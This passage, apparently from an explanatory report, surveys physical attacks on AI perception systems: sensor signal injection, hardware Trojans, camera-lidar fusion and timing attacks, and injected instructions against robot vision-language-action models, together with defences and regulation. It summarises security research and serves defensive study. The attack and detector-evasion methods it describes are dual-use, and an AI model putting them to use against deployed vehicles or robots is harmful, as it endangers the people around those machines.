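A stronger filter prevents aliasing, and an amplifier with a wider range prevents clipping, but both add cost or size. Stiffer springs would move the sensor's resonant frequency out of the attacker's range but make the sensor less sensitive. Foam around the chip weakens the sound but takes up space.

For devices already in use, Trippel and colleagues suggest changing when the software takes its readings. It can add a small random delay to each one, so that the attacker can't match the rhythm. It can also take two readings half a vibration apart. If the true acceleration is $s$ and the vibration adds $u$ to the first reading, it subtracts $u$ from the second, and the average is

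$$\frac{(s + u) + (s - u)}{2} = s$$

In tests on two sensors, both methods greatly weakened the false signal. Neither helps against the amplifier fault, where the false acceleration is already steady. Both also need software to control exactly when each reading happens, so they generally can't be used with sensors that digitise their own signals.

Choosing a sensor carefully protects a device only if the supplier delivers that sensor unaltered. *SenTrojan* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed that small hidden changes to a sensor's circuits can make a resistant model vulnerable again. Some of the changes add a few parts that respond only to a particular sound, light or radio signal. Others alter existing components so that they distort more. Across 14 sensors of six types, the trigger signal worked more than 95% of the time on average, and the sensors behaved almost normally until they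 received it. In some versions the false reading continued after the signal stopped, which rarely happens with ordinary signal injection, and lasted until somebody reset or replaced the sensor.

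## Does combining several sensors in one model stop the deception?

Combining sensors stops many simple attacks, but researchers have found several ways around it. The argument for sensor fusion is that an attacker must deceive sensors that work on different physical principles. A laser that adds a false car to a lidar's point cloud doesn't change the camera's image. To fool both sensors, the attacker has to make the same object appear in the same place at the same time. If the camera attack works 40% of the time and the lidar attack 50%, and the two are independent, both succeed only 20% of the time.

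That calculation assumes that the software rejects anything only one sensor detects, which would often be dangerous. At night, a lidar may detect a pedestrian whom the camera misses, and the car should still brake. Most systems therefore combine the readings instead of requiring them to match, so they can accept a false reading from just one sensor.

### Where the readings come together

Software can combine camera and lidar data at several stages. It can combine the raw data by matching each lidar point to a pixel and attaching the camera's information about that pixel to the point. A single model then looks for objects in the enriched point cloud. It can also process each sensor's data with a separate network and use another network to combine their activations. Or it can run a separate detector for each sensor and merge the two lists of objects. Some systems instead work in sequence, using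 the camera's detections to decide which part of the point cloud to search.

Merging final detections makes a conflict easy to find, because a program can check whether a car on the lidar's list is missing from the camera's. In the other designs, the model learns how much to rely on each sensor from training data that normally contains no attacks.

A small example shows how a false reading can win. Suppose a car is 20 metres ahead. The camera estimates 20 metres with a typical error of 4 metres, because a single camera judges distance poorly. An attacker makes the lidar report 40 metres, and the software assumes the lidar's usual error of 0.5 metres. A common method weights each reading by one over its squared error:

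$$\hat d = \frac{20/4^2 + 40/0.5^2}{1/4^2 + 1/0.5^2} \approx 39.7 \text{ metres}$$

The correct reading moves the result by only 30 centimetres. The software could compare the readings before averaging them, and a gap of 20 metres, five times the camera's typical error, would look suspicious. But if the attacker chooses a false reading of 26 metres instead, the gap is within the camera's normal range of error, and the result is 25.9 metres. With a third sensor, the software could take the middle reading instead of an average, which would help unless the attacker deceives two of the three.

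### A false car behind a real one

*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested how well fusion resists false lidar points, using eight perception algorithms.

| What the algorithm uses | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Lidar only | PointPillars, PointRCNN, PIXOR |
| Camera detections that select lidar points | Frustum PointNet, Frustum ConvNet |
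| Combined features | AVOD, EPNet |
| Combined detections | Baidu Apollo |

They first added a false car where the camera showed none. This fooled Frustum PointNet, Frustum ConvNet and AVOD less than 5% of the time in most cases, though none of the three had any special defence. EPNet did worse, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

The team then designed the frustum attack, which exploits the fact that a camera measures distance poorly. A box around a car in a picture shows the car's direction but not its distance. The car could be anywhere in a frustum, a pyramid with its tip cut off, which widens away from the camera. If the attacker places false lidar points inside the frustum, a few metres behind or in front of the real car, the points line up with the car in the picture, and the software may match the two.

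In one example, a real car 25 metres away reflected 238 lidar points. The team added 20 false points in a random pattern about 7 metres behind it. Frustum PointNet then detected a car at the false position and none at the real one.

The team simulated more than 75 million such attacks on seven of the algorithms, using recordings from KITTI, a public dataset of drives in Karlsruhe. Nearly 100% of the cars 15 to 40 metres away were "attackable", meaning that at least one combination of distance and number of points created a false car. A single attempt would succeed less often, because this figure assumes the attacker can try every combination. On average, though, fewer than 20 well-placed points were enough for nearly all the algorithms.

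To test Apollo, the team altered recorded data from a driving simulator, ran the software on it and replayed the resulting commands. The simulated car braked hard for an object that did not exist. In another calculation, 60 false points in each of five frames, over one second, made a car ahead appear to accelerate away. A cruise control that relied on this data would speed up towards the car, which had not moved away.

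The physical evidence is more limited. The team placed false points at chosen distances behind a real car, but the attack device and the lidar were stationary, and no vehicle was driving itself. The lidar was a VLP-16, an old model. Random pulse timing in newer models should make the attack harder, although the attack needs only a loose cluster of points, not the outline of a car.

Comparing the camera with the lidar does not reliably expose this attack, because their readings agree on direction. Two cameras side by side could estimate the distance independently. But in *Cyber-Attacks Can Fool LiDAR on Autonomous Vehicles*, Choi quotes Hallyburton as saying that no software had been validated enough to determine when such cameras and a lidar disagree, or how to respond. Full protection would also require several pairs of cameras around the car.

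### Deceiving the camera and the lidar together

The frustum attack needs a real car in the right direction, but Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, propose one that works on an empty road. An infrared projector would make the camera detect an object, while a second device would add matching points to the lidar's data. Both signals would have to arrive within the same cycle of the software, typically a tenth of a second or less. The attacker would also have to know how the two sensors line up and keep adjusting the projection as the car moved.

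Khan and Hasan simulated the attack instead of building this equipment. They pasted pictures of cars and pedestrians into 400 KITTI scenes and added matching lidar points 20 to 40 metres ahead. The detector accepted 342 of the 400 false objects, or 85.5%, including 88% of the cars and 83% of the pedestrians.

This result provides little evidence about fusion. The detector was PointPillars, which Hallyburton and colleagues class as lidar-only. Khan and Hasan describe feeding it lidar points enriched with camera data, but they don't report testing false lidar points alone for comparison, so the pasted pictures may have contributed little. The study shows that a detector can accept well-made false data with high confidence, but not that anyone could produce such data on a road.

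### One frame too late

An attacker can also make sensors disagree without falsifying anything they measure. Cameras typically take 30 to 60 pictures a second and lidars complete 10 to 20 scans, so the software has to work out which picture belongs with which scan. Each message carries a timestamp, and the software pairs a picture taken at $t_C$ with the scan whose timestamp $t_L$ is closest, as long as

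$$|t_C - t_L| \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a small tolerance. It does not check whether the picture and the scan show the same scene. If an old scan carries a new timestamp, the software combines it with a current picture.

In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) call this attack DejaVu. They delayed the data for MVXNet and BEVFusion, two detectors that combine camera and lidar. The table gives the detectors' accuracy at detecting cars, measured as mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 100.

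| Delay | MVXNet | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| Camera, one frame | Almost unchanged | About 82 |
| Lidar, one frame | 9.7 | 30.5 |
| Both, one frame | About 10 | 9.6 |

A single late lidar frame cut MVXNet's accuracy by 88.5%. Both detectors relied so heavily on lidar that a correct, current camera image could not make up for an old scan.

This measure counts a detection only if its position closely matches the real car's, so the drop does not mean that nine out of ten cars went undetected. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so detecting it at its earlier position can count as a miss. An error of a metre or two can still place a car in the wrong lane. Accuracy for pedestrians, who move more slowly, fell less, from 87.6 to 34.2.

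Software that follows cars from frame to frame depended more on the camera. Delaying the camera by three frames reduced tracking accuracy by 73%. Delaying both sensors by the same five frames reduced it by only 1.4%, because the picture and the scan still matched. Random delays of up to five frames reduced accuracy by 60.5%.

### Why the clock is a target

Sensor timestamps are comparable only if the sensors' clocks are synchronized. In many modern cars, the computers synchronize to one reference clock over the internal network. The usual protocol gives this role to whichever device advertises the best clock, and it has no built-in way to verify who sent a message. An attacker who takes over the reference clock can disrupt the timing of every sensor at once without changing the sensors' readings.

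Shahriar and colleagues attacked the clock synchronization on a test network of four small computers, two of which replayed recorded camera and lidar data. One of the other computers took over as the reference clock and repeatedly set the time back. The software then paired pictures and scans from different moments, although their timestamps appeared to match.

In a second test, the researchers sent old lidar scans with new timestamps to Autoware in a driving simulator. In one run, the simulated car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another, it braked for a vehicle that had already passed.

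Shahriar and colleagues did not test a real vehicle. The attacker also needs access to the car's internal network, so a dishonest repairer or supplier, or a remote intruder, is better placed to carry out this attack than a passer-by. Signed timestamps would stop some versions of it. Shahriar and colleagues also suggest comparing several clocks, including satellite time, but an attacker could falsify satellite time by spoofing the signals.

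### Robots that combine pictures and speech

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) also combine different kinds of input, but this gives limited protection. A camera and a lidar both measure where a car is, so each can be used to check the other. A picture of a table and the instruction "pick up the red cube" contain different information, so if an attacker changes the instruction, nothing in the picture shows that it is wrong.

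Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Menace*, tested six kinds of camera attack and two kinds of microphone attack on four VLAs. The models received speech only as text transcribed by separate software, so they could not detect an unusual voice. The team first simulated the attacks on four sets of tasks, then carried them out on a real robot arm with two cameras and a microphone.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that two of the models, π0 and π0-fast, completed. The simulated figures are averages over the four sets, with the camera attacks at their strongest setting. Each real-world figure comes from only ten trials of picking up and placing a block.

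| Disturbance | π0, simulated | π0, real | π0-fast, simulated | π0-fast, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 100 | 86 | 100 |
| Dazzling laser | 53 | 0 | 61 | 0 |
| Projected light | 91 | 10 | 84 | 0 |
| Coloured stripes from a laser | 76 | 30 | 78 | 0 |
| Coloured stripes from radio waves | 93 | 60 | 84 | 0 |
| Wrongly joined picture from radio waves | 76 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| Blur from ultrasound | 61 | 10 | 68 | 0 |
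| Noise over the instruction | 18 | 0 | 38 | 30 |
| Added false instruction | 78 | 90 | 86 | 90 |

Lu and colleagues describe the real and simulated results as closely aligned, but the camera attacks disrupted these two models far more on the real arm than in simulation. Projected light hardly affected π0-fast in simulation and stopped it completely in reality. During the real attacks, the arm dropped objects, hit its surroundings, picked up the wrong things or moved erratically. The models had learned the real task from only one hour of demonstrations, which may have made them more fragile. Whatever the reason for the gap, a good result in simulation is weak evidence that a robot is safe.

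The microphone attacks were more effective when a model needed the instruction to identify the task. In simulated tasks that shared a scene and differed only in the instruction, noise cut the four models' success rates from 79–98% to about 10% or less. In other sets, the task was often clear from the image, and the model OpenVLA-OFT still completed 98% of one set without hearing the instruction.

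That model follows instructions especially closely, which made it vulnerable. An added instruction not to move cut its success from 97% to 2% in simulation, and from eight out of ten trials to none on the real arm. The same instruction had little effect on π0-fast, perhaps because it had partly memorised which actions went with which scene.

Other tests support the same conclusion. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, disrupted VLAs with carefully chosen lighting. Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, tested 17 kinds of disturbance to models' actions, instructions, surroundings and observations, and found that disturbing the actions did the most harm.

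### How one error grows

A VLA often plans a series of movements, called an action chunk, from one set of pictures. A disturbed picture can send the whole chunk in the wrong direction, and the next chunk starts from the wrong position. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SilentDrift, an attack that adds small errors within a chunk. If each of 50 movements is off by a millimetre in the same direction, the gripper ends up 5 centimetres from its target, although no single movement looks wrong.

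Longer tasks also give a robot more chances to fail. If it completes each step of an $n$-step task with probability $p$, it finishes the task with probability $p^n$. Lowering $p$ from 99% to 95% cuts the success rate of a ten-step task from about 90% to 60%. This calculation treats the steps as independent. In practice, a robot may recover from a mistake, or the mistake may make the next step harder.

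The *Phantom Menace* results partly fit this pattern. Moderate blur lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate only from 97.6% to 96.8% on one set of short tasks, but from 94.5% to 36.2% on long tasks. Task length cannot be the only cause, because the same blur halved the success rate on short tasks that required telling objects apart.

Liu and colleagues argue in their survey that researchers should measure how far a robot strays and whether it collides, as well as how much its input changed. They also find that evidence from real robots is weaker than evidence from digital tests.

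### Checking one sensor against another

A robot arm has a useful independent reference, the sensors in its own joints. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, use them to check the camera:

1. The joint sensors and the known shape of the arm show where the arm should appear in the picture.
2. The software examines the model's internal features to find where the model perceives the arm.
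3. If the two positions are too far apart, the software treats this as an attack and blocks the parts of the picture that contribute most to the mismatch.

On a real robot arm, OpenVLA completed a task in 19 of 20 trials without an attack and in 5 of 20 with one. With the defence, it completed 16 of 20, and the software detected the attack every time. Attacks designed to avoid detection lost most of their effect.

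The attacks were adversarial patches, patterns that the camera records accurately, so the result does not show how the check would perform against lasers or radio waves. The check seems likely to detect a disturbance that hides or distorts the arm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss one that changes only the object the arm should pick up.

Shahriar and colleagues trained a detector for cars to compare features of the picture and the scan over three successive pairs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.97 and 0.99 on two datasets when the delays were constant. Random delays were harder to tell from ordinary timing variations, and the scores fell to 0.92 and 0.88.

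### Training and slowing down

Developers can also train a model on disturbed pictures. Lu and colleagues included simulated camera attacks in 30% of the training data. Under moderate blur, OpenVLA's average success rose from almost zero to 44%, and OpenVLA-OFT's from 68% to 97%. Success without an attack fell by about 3% on average. But they tested the models only in simulation, against the same six kinds of attack used in training. Even after this training, OpenVLA completed only 16% of tasks when radio interference caused parts of the picture to be joined wrongly.

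Such training can have side effects. Watanabe and colleagues found that making a VLA robust to changes in lighting can leave it blind to colour, which is a serious problem for a robot that has to find a red cube. Guo and colleagues found that training models to resist visual disturbances did not make them more robust to other kinds of disturbance.

Another option is to leave out one sensor's data at random during training, so that the model learns to work without it. This should help when a sensor fails or the software excludes it, but it does not teach the model to recognise a plausible false reading.

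When sensors disagree and the software cannot tell which is wrong, the car can slow down. Shahriar and colleagues recommend this, along with keeping a greater distance and handing over some control, but they did not test it. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that needs 20 metres to stop from 60 km/h needs about 5 metres from 30 km/h. The lower speed also leaves more time to notice a hidden pedestrian or recover from a late scan. But anyone who can make the sensors disagree can then slow the car down, which may be all the attacker wants. This response also depends on the software noticing a disagreement, and the frustum attack works by avoiding one.

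## How can a system detect a false sensor signal?

Comparing sensors reveals a false reading only if it makes the sensors disagree. Designers can also keep false signals out of the sensors or give each one a way to check itself.

### Keeping the signal out

Shielding works best when the sensor doesn't need the kind of energy the attacker sends. A camera doesn't need radio waves, so the only drawbacks of putting a metal case around it are added weight, size and expense. *ReThink* (2024), a study of radio interference with power inverters, simulated metal shielding and found that a thickness of 2 millimetres would meet military and aviation requirements under ideal conditions.

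A camera's case can't be fully sealed because it needs openings for the lens and the cable. The cable is probably the bigger problem because it can pick up radio waves outside the case and carry them in. The waves in many camera experiments are metres long and barely pass through an opening the size of a lens. Ordinary certification doesn't guarantee protection either. Zhang, Yang and colleagues note that earlier attacks worked on products that met the standards for radio interference, which deal with accidental interference.

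Many cables reduce interference by carrying each signal twice, as $s$ on one wire and $-s$ on the other. The receiver subtracts the second from the first, so interference $n$ that reaches both wires equally cancels out:

$$(s + n) - (-s + n) = 2s$$

If the second wire picks up only $0.9n$, a remainder of $0.1n$ gets through, and a strong transmitter can make that remainder large enough to matter. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* therefore lists making the inputs more symmetrical as a defence.

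Filters tend to reduce performance more. A filter that removes fast vibrations from an accelerometer's signal also weakens its response to a sudden knock. An infrared-blocking filter keeps invisible light out of a camera, but a security camera that relies on infrared lamps would see nothing at night. A lidar's filter has to let through the lidar's own wavelength, which is also the wavelength the attacker uses. Xiao and colleagues describe the general problem that the more sensitive a sensor is to weak genuine signals, the less energy an attacker needs to disturb it.

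A cover can filter sound before it reaches a microphone. Ning, Wang and Tang (2025), in *MetaGuardian*, describe a 3D-printed resin cover with small hollow chambers, each of which absorbs sound near one frequency,

$$f = \frac{v}{4(h + r)}$$

where $v$ is the speed of sound, $h$ the chamber's depth and $r$ the radius of its neck. If $h + r$ is 3.4 millimetres, the chamber absorbs sound at about 25 kilohertz. A single chamber covers a range of only 1 to 2 kilohertz, so blocking everything from 16 to 40 kilohertz would take about 13. Ning and colleagues placed the chambers a tenth of a millimetre apart, where they affect each other's resonance, and needed only three.

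The cover's chambers take up less than a cubic centimetre, and its opaque resin also blocks lasers. In controlled tests, the cover stopped every inaudible attack tested at the distances where those attacks normally work. Another part of the cover amplifies sound between 2 and 4 kilohertz to disrupt commands hidden in music. Speech also uses those frequencies, so the amplification has to be weak enough that the assistant can still recognise its owner's words.

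A hood around a camera or lidar limits the directions from which an attacker's beam can reach it, but also narrows the sensor's field of view.

### Going silent at random moments

Sensors that send out their own signal, such as lidar and radar, can test whether an echo is genuine. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) describes a method called PyCRA, in which the sensor stops transmitting at random moments but keeps listening. Real objects then have nothing to reflect, so anything the sensor still receives is false.

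Suppose an attacker notices half of the silent moments in time and misses the other half. The chance of escaping ten of them is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{1024}$$

or about one in a thousand. Each silence costs the sensor some measuring time, so it should last only milliseconds.

In practice, the sensor's own signal takes time to fade. In one of Shoukry and colleagues' examples, it took 35 milliseconds to disappear, while the attacker's took 2. PyCRA therefore predicts how the genuine signal should fade, subtracts the prediction from what the sensor receives, and raises an alarm if too much is left over. The team tested this on magnetic sensors of the kind that measure wheel speed. In their simulation, a car braking on ice skidded off the road when one wheel's sensor reported too low a speed.

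The software can also use the silence to decide which part of a mixed signal to keep. If the sensor receives one vibration at 50 hertz and another at 120, the genuine one fades as predicted, and the software can ignore the other.

All of this depends on the attacker reacting slowly. Shoukry and colleagues argue that no attacker's equipment can stop transmitting instantly, and they propose making the sensor's signal faint for a while so that attackers need longer to notice a silence. But in *Sampling Race*, Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) used a cheap microcontroller and a few simple parts to bypass PyCRA completely on a medical drop counter, which measures the flow of an infusion.

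An attacker can exploit the gaps between a digital receiver's readings, because the receiver misses what happens in them. If the readings are a time $T$ apart and the attacker needs a time $\tau$ to notice a silence and stop transmitting, the receiver has only a $\tau/T$ chance of detecting the attacker during a silence that begins at a random point between two readings. With readings every millisecond and a reaction time of 10 microseconds, that chance is 1%. The attacker escapes ten silences about 90% of the time, instead of once in a thousand.

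Some attackers don't need to react when a sensor pauses its transmissions to check for false signals. In the radar attack *mmSpoof*, the false echo stops by itself whenever the radar stops transmitting. Pausing should work better against a lidar attacker who fires pulses blindly, because those pulses keep arriving. The lidar would then detect the attack, but it would not recover the points it had lost.

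### Pixels that should stay dark

Cameras, microphones and accelerometers only receive. A camera can't switch off the daylight to see what remains, so it needs some other reference.

A system can measure the same signal in two ways and check whether the results agree. Xiao and colleagues mention a detector that digitises a sensor's output with more than one converter. If a sound shakes an accelerometer at 5,010 hertz, a converter that takes 1,000 readings a second registers a sway of 10 hertz, while one that takes 990 registers 60 hertz. Both converters would register a real 10-hertz sway as 10 hertz.

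Another option is a dummy circuit that picks up interference but not the quantity the sensor measures. Duplicating an image sensor with millions of pixels would be impractical, but many image sensors already have covered pixels, which the camera uses as a reference for black. The sensor sends each row's covered pixels to the processor with the rest of the row, so a radio signal that corrupts the picture is likely to disturb them too.

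The detector that Zhang, Yang and colleagues published in September 2026 measures how much the covered pixels' values vary within a frame and raises an alarm when the variation exceeds a fixed threshold. The standard deviation averaged 1.5 without an attack and 40.4 with one.

With the threshold set so that missed attacks and false alarms were equally common, both rates were 2.7% for the main camera, so the detector caught 97.3% of the attacked frames. Across four image sensors, the rates ranged from 0.9% to 4.2%. On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, the calculation took 0.000135 seconds per frame, about 0.4% of the time available at 30 frames a second. A neural network was slightly more accurate but took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per frame, which is too slow for live video.

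At 30 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 2.7% produces about 2,900 false alarms an hour. Zhang, Yang and colleagues suggest a majority vote over several frames. If the errors are independent and the camera sounds an alarm only when at least three frames in a group of five look suspicious, false alarms drop to about four an hour, and detecting an attack takes about a sixth of a second. But interference from a nearby phone or radio mast could disturb many frames in a row, and the laboratory tests did not measure how often that would happen.

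The team tested the antenna at distances of up to 20 centimetres, where the signal no longer had a visible effect. They had to tape over ordinary pixels because manufacturers rarely give users access to the built-in covered ones. A finished product would therefore need the sensor maker's cooperation, though the team reports that a leading manufacturer considers the method feasible. The method detects only radio interference, because a laser stripe or a blur from ultrasound leaves the covered pixels dark.

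The camera also needs a way to respond to an alarm. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues cite a method that discards part of the image while preserving at least about 80% of a model's normal performance.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Most detectors work well against an attacker who does not try to evade them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues calculate that an attack would escape detection in 30 frames in a row with a probability of $0.027^{30}$, or about $10^{-47}$. This assumes that the chance of detection in each frame is independent of the others. But a signal weak enough to stay below the threshold in one frame will probably stay below it in the next, because the antenna, the camera and the power are the same.

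Measurements showed that at low power, the stripes in the picture were barely noticeable, but the attack was still detectable in the covered pixels. An attacker who weakens the signal to avoid detection may therefore make it too weak to fool the model.

An attacker might also try to evade detection by pausing the signal while the covered pixels' values are on the cable. These pixels make up about 0.6% of each row. With 1,944 rows per frame and 30 frames a second, the pause would have to hit the right tenth of a microsecond in every row. This would be very difficult, but the main experiments did not include an attacker who tried it or who tuned the signal to stay below the threshold.

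Detectors that rely on predictions can miss slow changes. Xiao and colleagues review monitors that use a model of the machine to predict a sensor's next reading. If a robot's motors are running at a steady speed, a sudden jump in its measured speed is suspicious. But the monitor has to tolerate small differences because wheels slip and no model is perfect. If it tolerates an error of 0.1 metres per second, an attacker can add 0.09 to the measured speed, and after a minute the robot's estimate of its position is 5.4 metres off. A tighter limit would slow this drift but cause more false alarms.

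### Signed pictures

A camera can sign its pictures so that others can check where they came from. It holds a private key, $d$, and calculates

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_d\big(H(\text{picture}, \text{time}, \text{settings})\big)$$

where $H$ is a hash. Anyone can recalculate the hash and check the signature $\sigma$ with the matching public key, which the manufacturer certifies. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, and the check fails.

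Signing the camera's images would help against someone who cuts into a security camera's cable and plays a recording. Images from another source would have no valid signature. An old recording from the same camera would have one, so the receiver also has to check the time or a frame counter.

A camera's digital signature shows which device signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the light entering the lens gave an accurate view of the scene. The camera will sign a photograph of a screen, or of a street with a laser stripe across the image.

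It also matters where the device signs the picture. If the main processor signs it after it has travelled along the cable, the signature covers any stripes that radio waves added on the way. If the sensor chip signed its own output, the system could detect that damage. Xiao and colleagues mention early work in this direction, which uses tiny differences between a sensor's light-sensitive elements to encrypt its output.

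Nikon's signing scheme failed in 2025 without anyone disturbing the sensor. Firmware released on 27 August let the Z6III camera sign pictures under C2PA, an industry standard for recording a file's origin. The service was mainly for news organisations and others who need trustworthy pictures. Nikon had suspended it by 5 September. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025), the photographer Adam Horshack had found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could combine a signed and an unsigned picture into one signed file.

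Horshack later got the Nikon Z6 III to sign an exact digital copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane (PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025)). The cryptography worked as designed, but the software signed a picture that had never come from the camera's sensor.

Nikon then revoked all the certificates it had issued, but this did not fully solve the problem. Cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service. The common checking tools also didn't look for revoked certificates by default, so they still accepted the pug image. They rejected it when Horshack turned that check on.

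Nikon's service was still disabled on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). Other manufacturers have continued, and in May Canon (2026) announced a C2PA system for news organisations. It covers two camera models, initially in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and provides trusted timestamps as well as signatures.

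### A sensor altered before installation

Signatures don't help if the sensor itself is compromised, because the device will sign its false readings. In *SenTrojan*, published in November 2026, Wang and colleagues used two kinds of hardware Trojan to make sensors fail in response to a hidden trigger such as ultrasound.

The first adds a small circuit of 11 to 15 common parts that detects the trigger. In several versions, the circuit acts only after the trigger has lasted about four seconds, longer than a brief factory test. In a test with a brake-pedal pressure sensor connected to a driving simulator, triggering such a circuit made the simulated car fail to brake and hit an obstacle.

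The second kind adds at most one part and worsens an existing weakness. Lengthening a temperature sensor's wires from 1 to 10 centimetres let radio waves cause errors of up to 27.1 degrees, compared with 5.6 degrees before. An inspector who noticed the longer wires might attribute them to careless manufacturing.

Ordinary acceptance tests would probably miss both alterations. A buyer tests a pressure sensor with pressure, not with ultrasound, and the altered sensors' normal readings stayed within 3% of those from the original sensors. Wang and colleagues suggest exposing sensors to sound, light and radio waves as well, though these tests could still miss a trigger with a long delay or an unusual pattern. Comparing a sensor's electrical properties with those of a trusted unit can reveal added circuits, but is much less likely to reveal a longer wire.

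Power consumption may be a more useful sign of tampering than Wang and colleagues allow. It differed by up to 16.5% between altered and original sensors under the same conditions. They argue that power use also varies with what a sensor is measuring, but an inspector could keep that constant. The buyer would still need at least one sensor known to be genuine, and would have to check samples from every delivery, since a supplier could alter only some of the sensors.

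The team tested no cameras or lidars, and most of their Trojans were prototypes on separate circuit boards. They built one into a microphone module, where it took up about 6 by 2 millimetres. The study shows that such sensors work, but it doesn't show that anyone could get a particular carmaker to buy them. Shielding still helps against these Trojans because it can also block the trigger.

### What the rules require of carmakers

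UN Regulation No. 155, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), makes cybersecurity a condition for approving a vehicle type. The European Union has applied it to all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer must run an audited system for managing cyber risks, including those from its suppliers. For each vehicle type, it must assess the risks and take proportionate steps to reduce them. It must also monitor for attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year.

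An annex lists threats that every assessment must consider. Those involving sensors include false satellite-navigation messages, interference with sensors, replacement of a sensor with unauthorised hardware, and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet against a gearbox sensor. For this kind of physical manipulation, the annex calls for measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access. These measures are suited to tampering by someone who fits a magnet or swaps a part, but they do little against a laser aimed at a sensor from the roadside.

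ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard from 2021, describes how to do the work, and manufacturers commonly use it to show that they comply with the regulation. They identify what an attacker could damage, rate how serious the harm would be and how feasible the attack is, and decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. They can rate feasibility by the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker needs. By that measure, tracking a moving car's lidar with a laser would count as hard, and a manufacturer might accept the risk if it could justify the decision.

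Neither document specifies a level of shielding, a detector or a maximum rate of missed attacks, so two approved cars can differ greatly in how well they resist a false signal. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations, and Regulation 155 covers road vehicles such as cars, vans, lorries and buses, but not pavement delivery robots.

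## How much of this has happened outside the laboratory?

People interfere with AI-controlled machines in public fairly often, but almost always by crude means. Car owners hang weights on steering wheels, protesters put traffic cones on robotaxis, and vandals slash tyres. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no confirmed cases of criminals using GPU Rowhammer, lidar spoofing or fault injection against an AI model.

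### Owners who want fewer warnings

Tesla's Autopilot steers and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. To check that the driver is holding the wheel, the car measures torque, the turning force on the wheel, and gives a warning if it detects none for a while. A weight on one side of the wheel produces torque all the time. According to InsideEVs, an orange or a ball wedged into the wheel had the same effect in older Teslas, but Tesla addressed this trick in later models.

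By 2018 a company was selling the Autopilot Buddy, a ready-made device that clamped onto the steering wheel with magnets (Fleishman, 2018, *Device That Fools Tesla's Autopilot Is in Government's Crosshairs*). The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sent the company a cease-and-desist letter and gave it ten days to certify that it had ended all US marketing and sales (NHTSA, 2018, *CONSUMER ADVISORY*).

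The device applies real torque, so the torque sensor's reading is correct. The check fails because torque doesn't prove that the driver is paying attention. A better torque sensor wouldn't fix this, so the car needs a different check, such as a camera that watches the driver.

Some owners may not have needed a device. In a later order to Tesla, NHTSA said owners might be able to change Autopilot's settings so that the car went for long periods without prompting them to put a hand on the wheel. This resembles the hidden "Elon mode" that the Berlin researchers reportedly found on an Autopilot computer.

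NHTSA eventually held the carmaker responsible as well as the people who got around its checks. It investigated Autopilot crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. It concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings were in some circumstances insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in 2023, and NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) lists 2,002,587 of them, or 98.6%, as remedied by July 2025. In 2024 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

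"Misuse" covers drivers who stopped watching the road as well as drivers who used a weight or changed a setting. NHTSA's findings don't separate the two groups, so the 13 crashes are not a count of tampering.

Owners of accelerators have used more advanced methods. Kate's voltage glitch on an NVIDIA mining card is a real case of fault injection against AI hardware. At a hacker meeting in Darmstadt in September 2026, Krohn presented a way to unlock the same type of card. Both wanted more computing power, and neither was trying to make an AI model give wrong answers.

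### Protesters, vandals and a man with eggs

In July 2023, an anonymous San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel began stopping robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. California's regulator was about to decide whether Waymo and Cruise could expand their driverless services in the city. The protesters thought the cars were unsafe and took resources away from public transport. One organiser told NPR, in a report carried by KQED, that the group also liked the image of a car with billions of dollars behind it "being disabled by a common traffic cone".

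Activists in San Francisco have stopped robotaxis by placing orange cones on their bonnets, and each car stays where it is until a technician resets it, according to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* (2023). A Mission Local reporter watched them stop one car from each company within 45 minutes. From experience, the activists expected a rescue team in as little as ten minutes. Cruise told Fortune (2023) that the protest had little impact on its fleet, which is plausible for the fleet as a whole, though a single stopped car can still block a street.

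A cone on a car's bonnet may block part of a camera's view, but the cameras and lidar can also detect it correctly, and the cones did not falsify any sensor's reading. Staying put is reasonable when the car's software cannot determine why the cone is there. Programming cars to ignore cones would be dangerous at roadworks.

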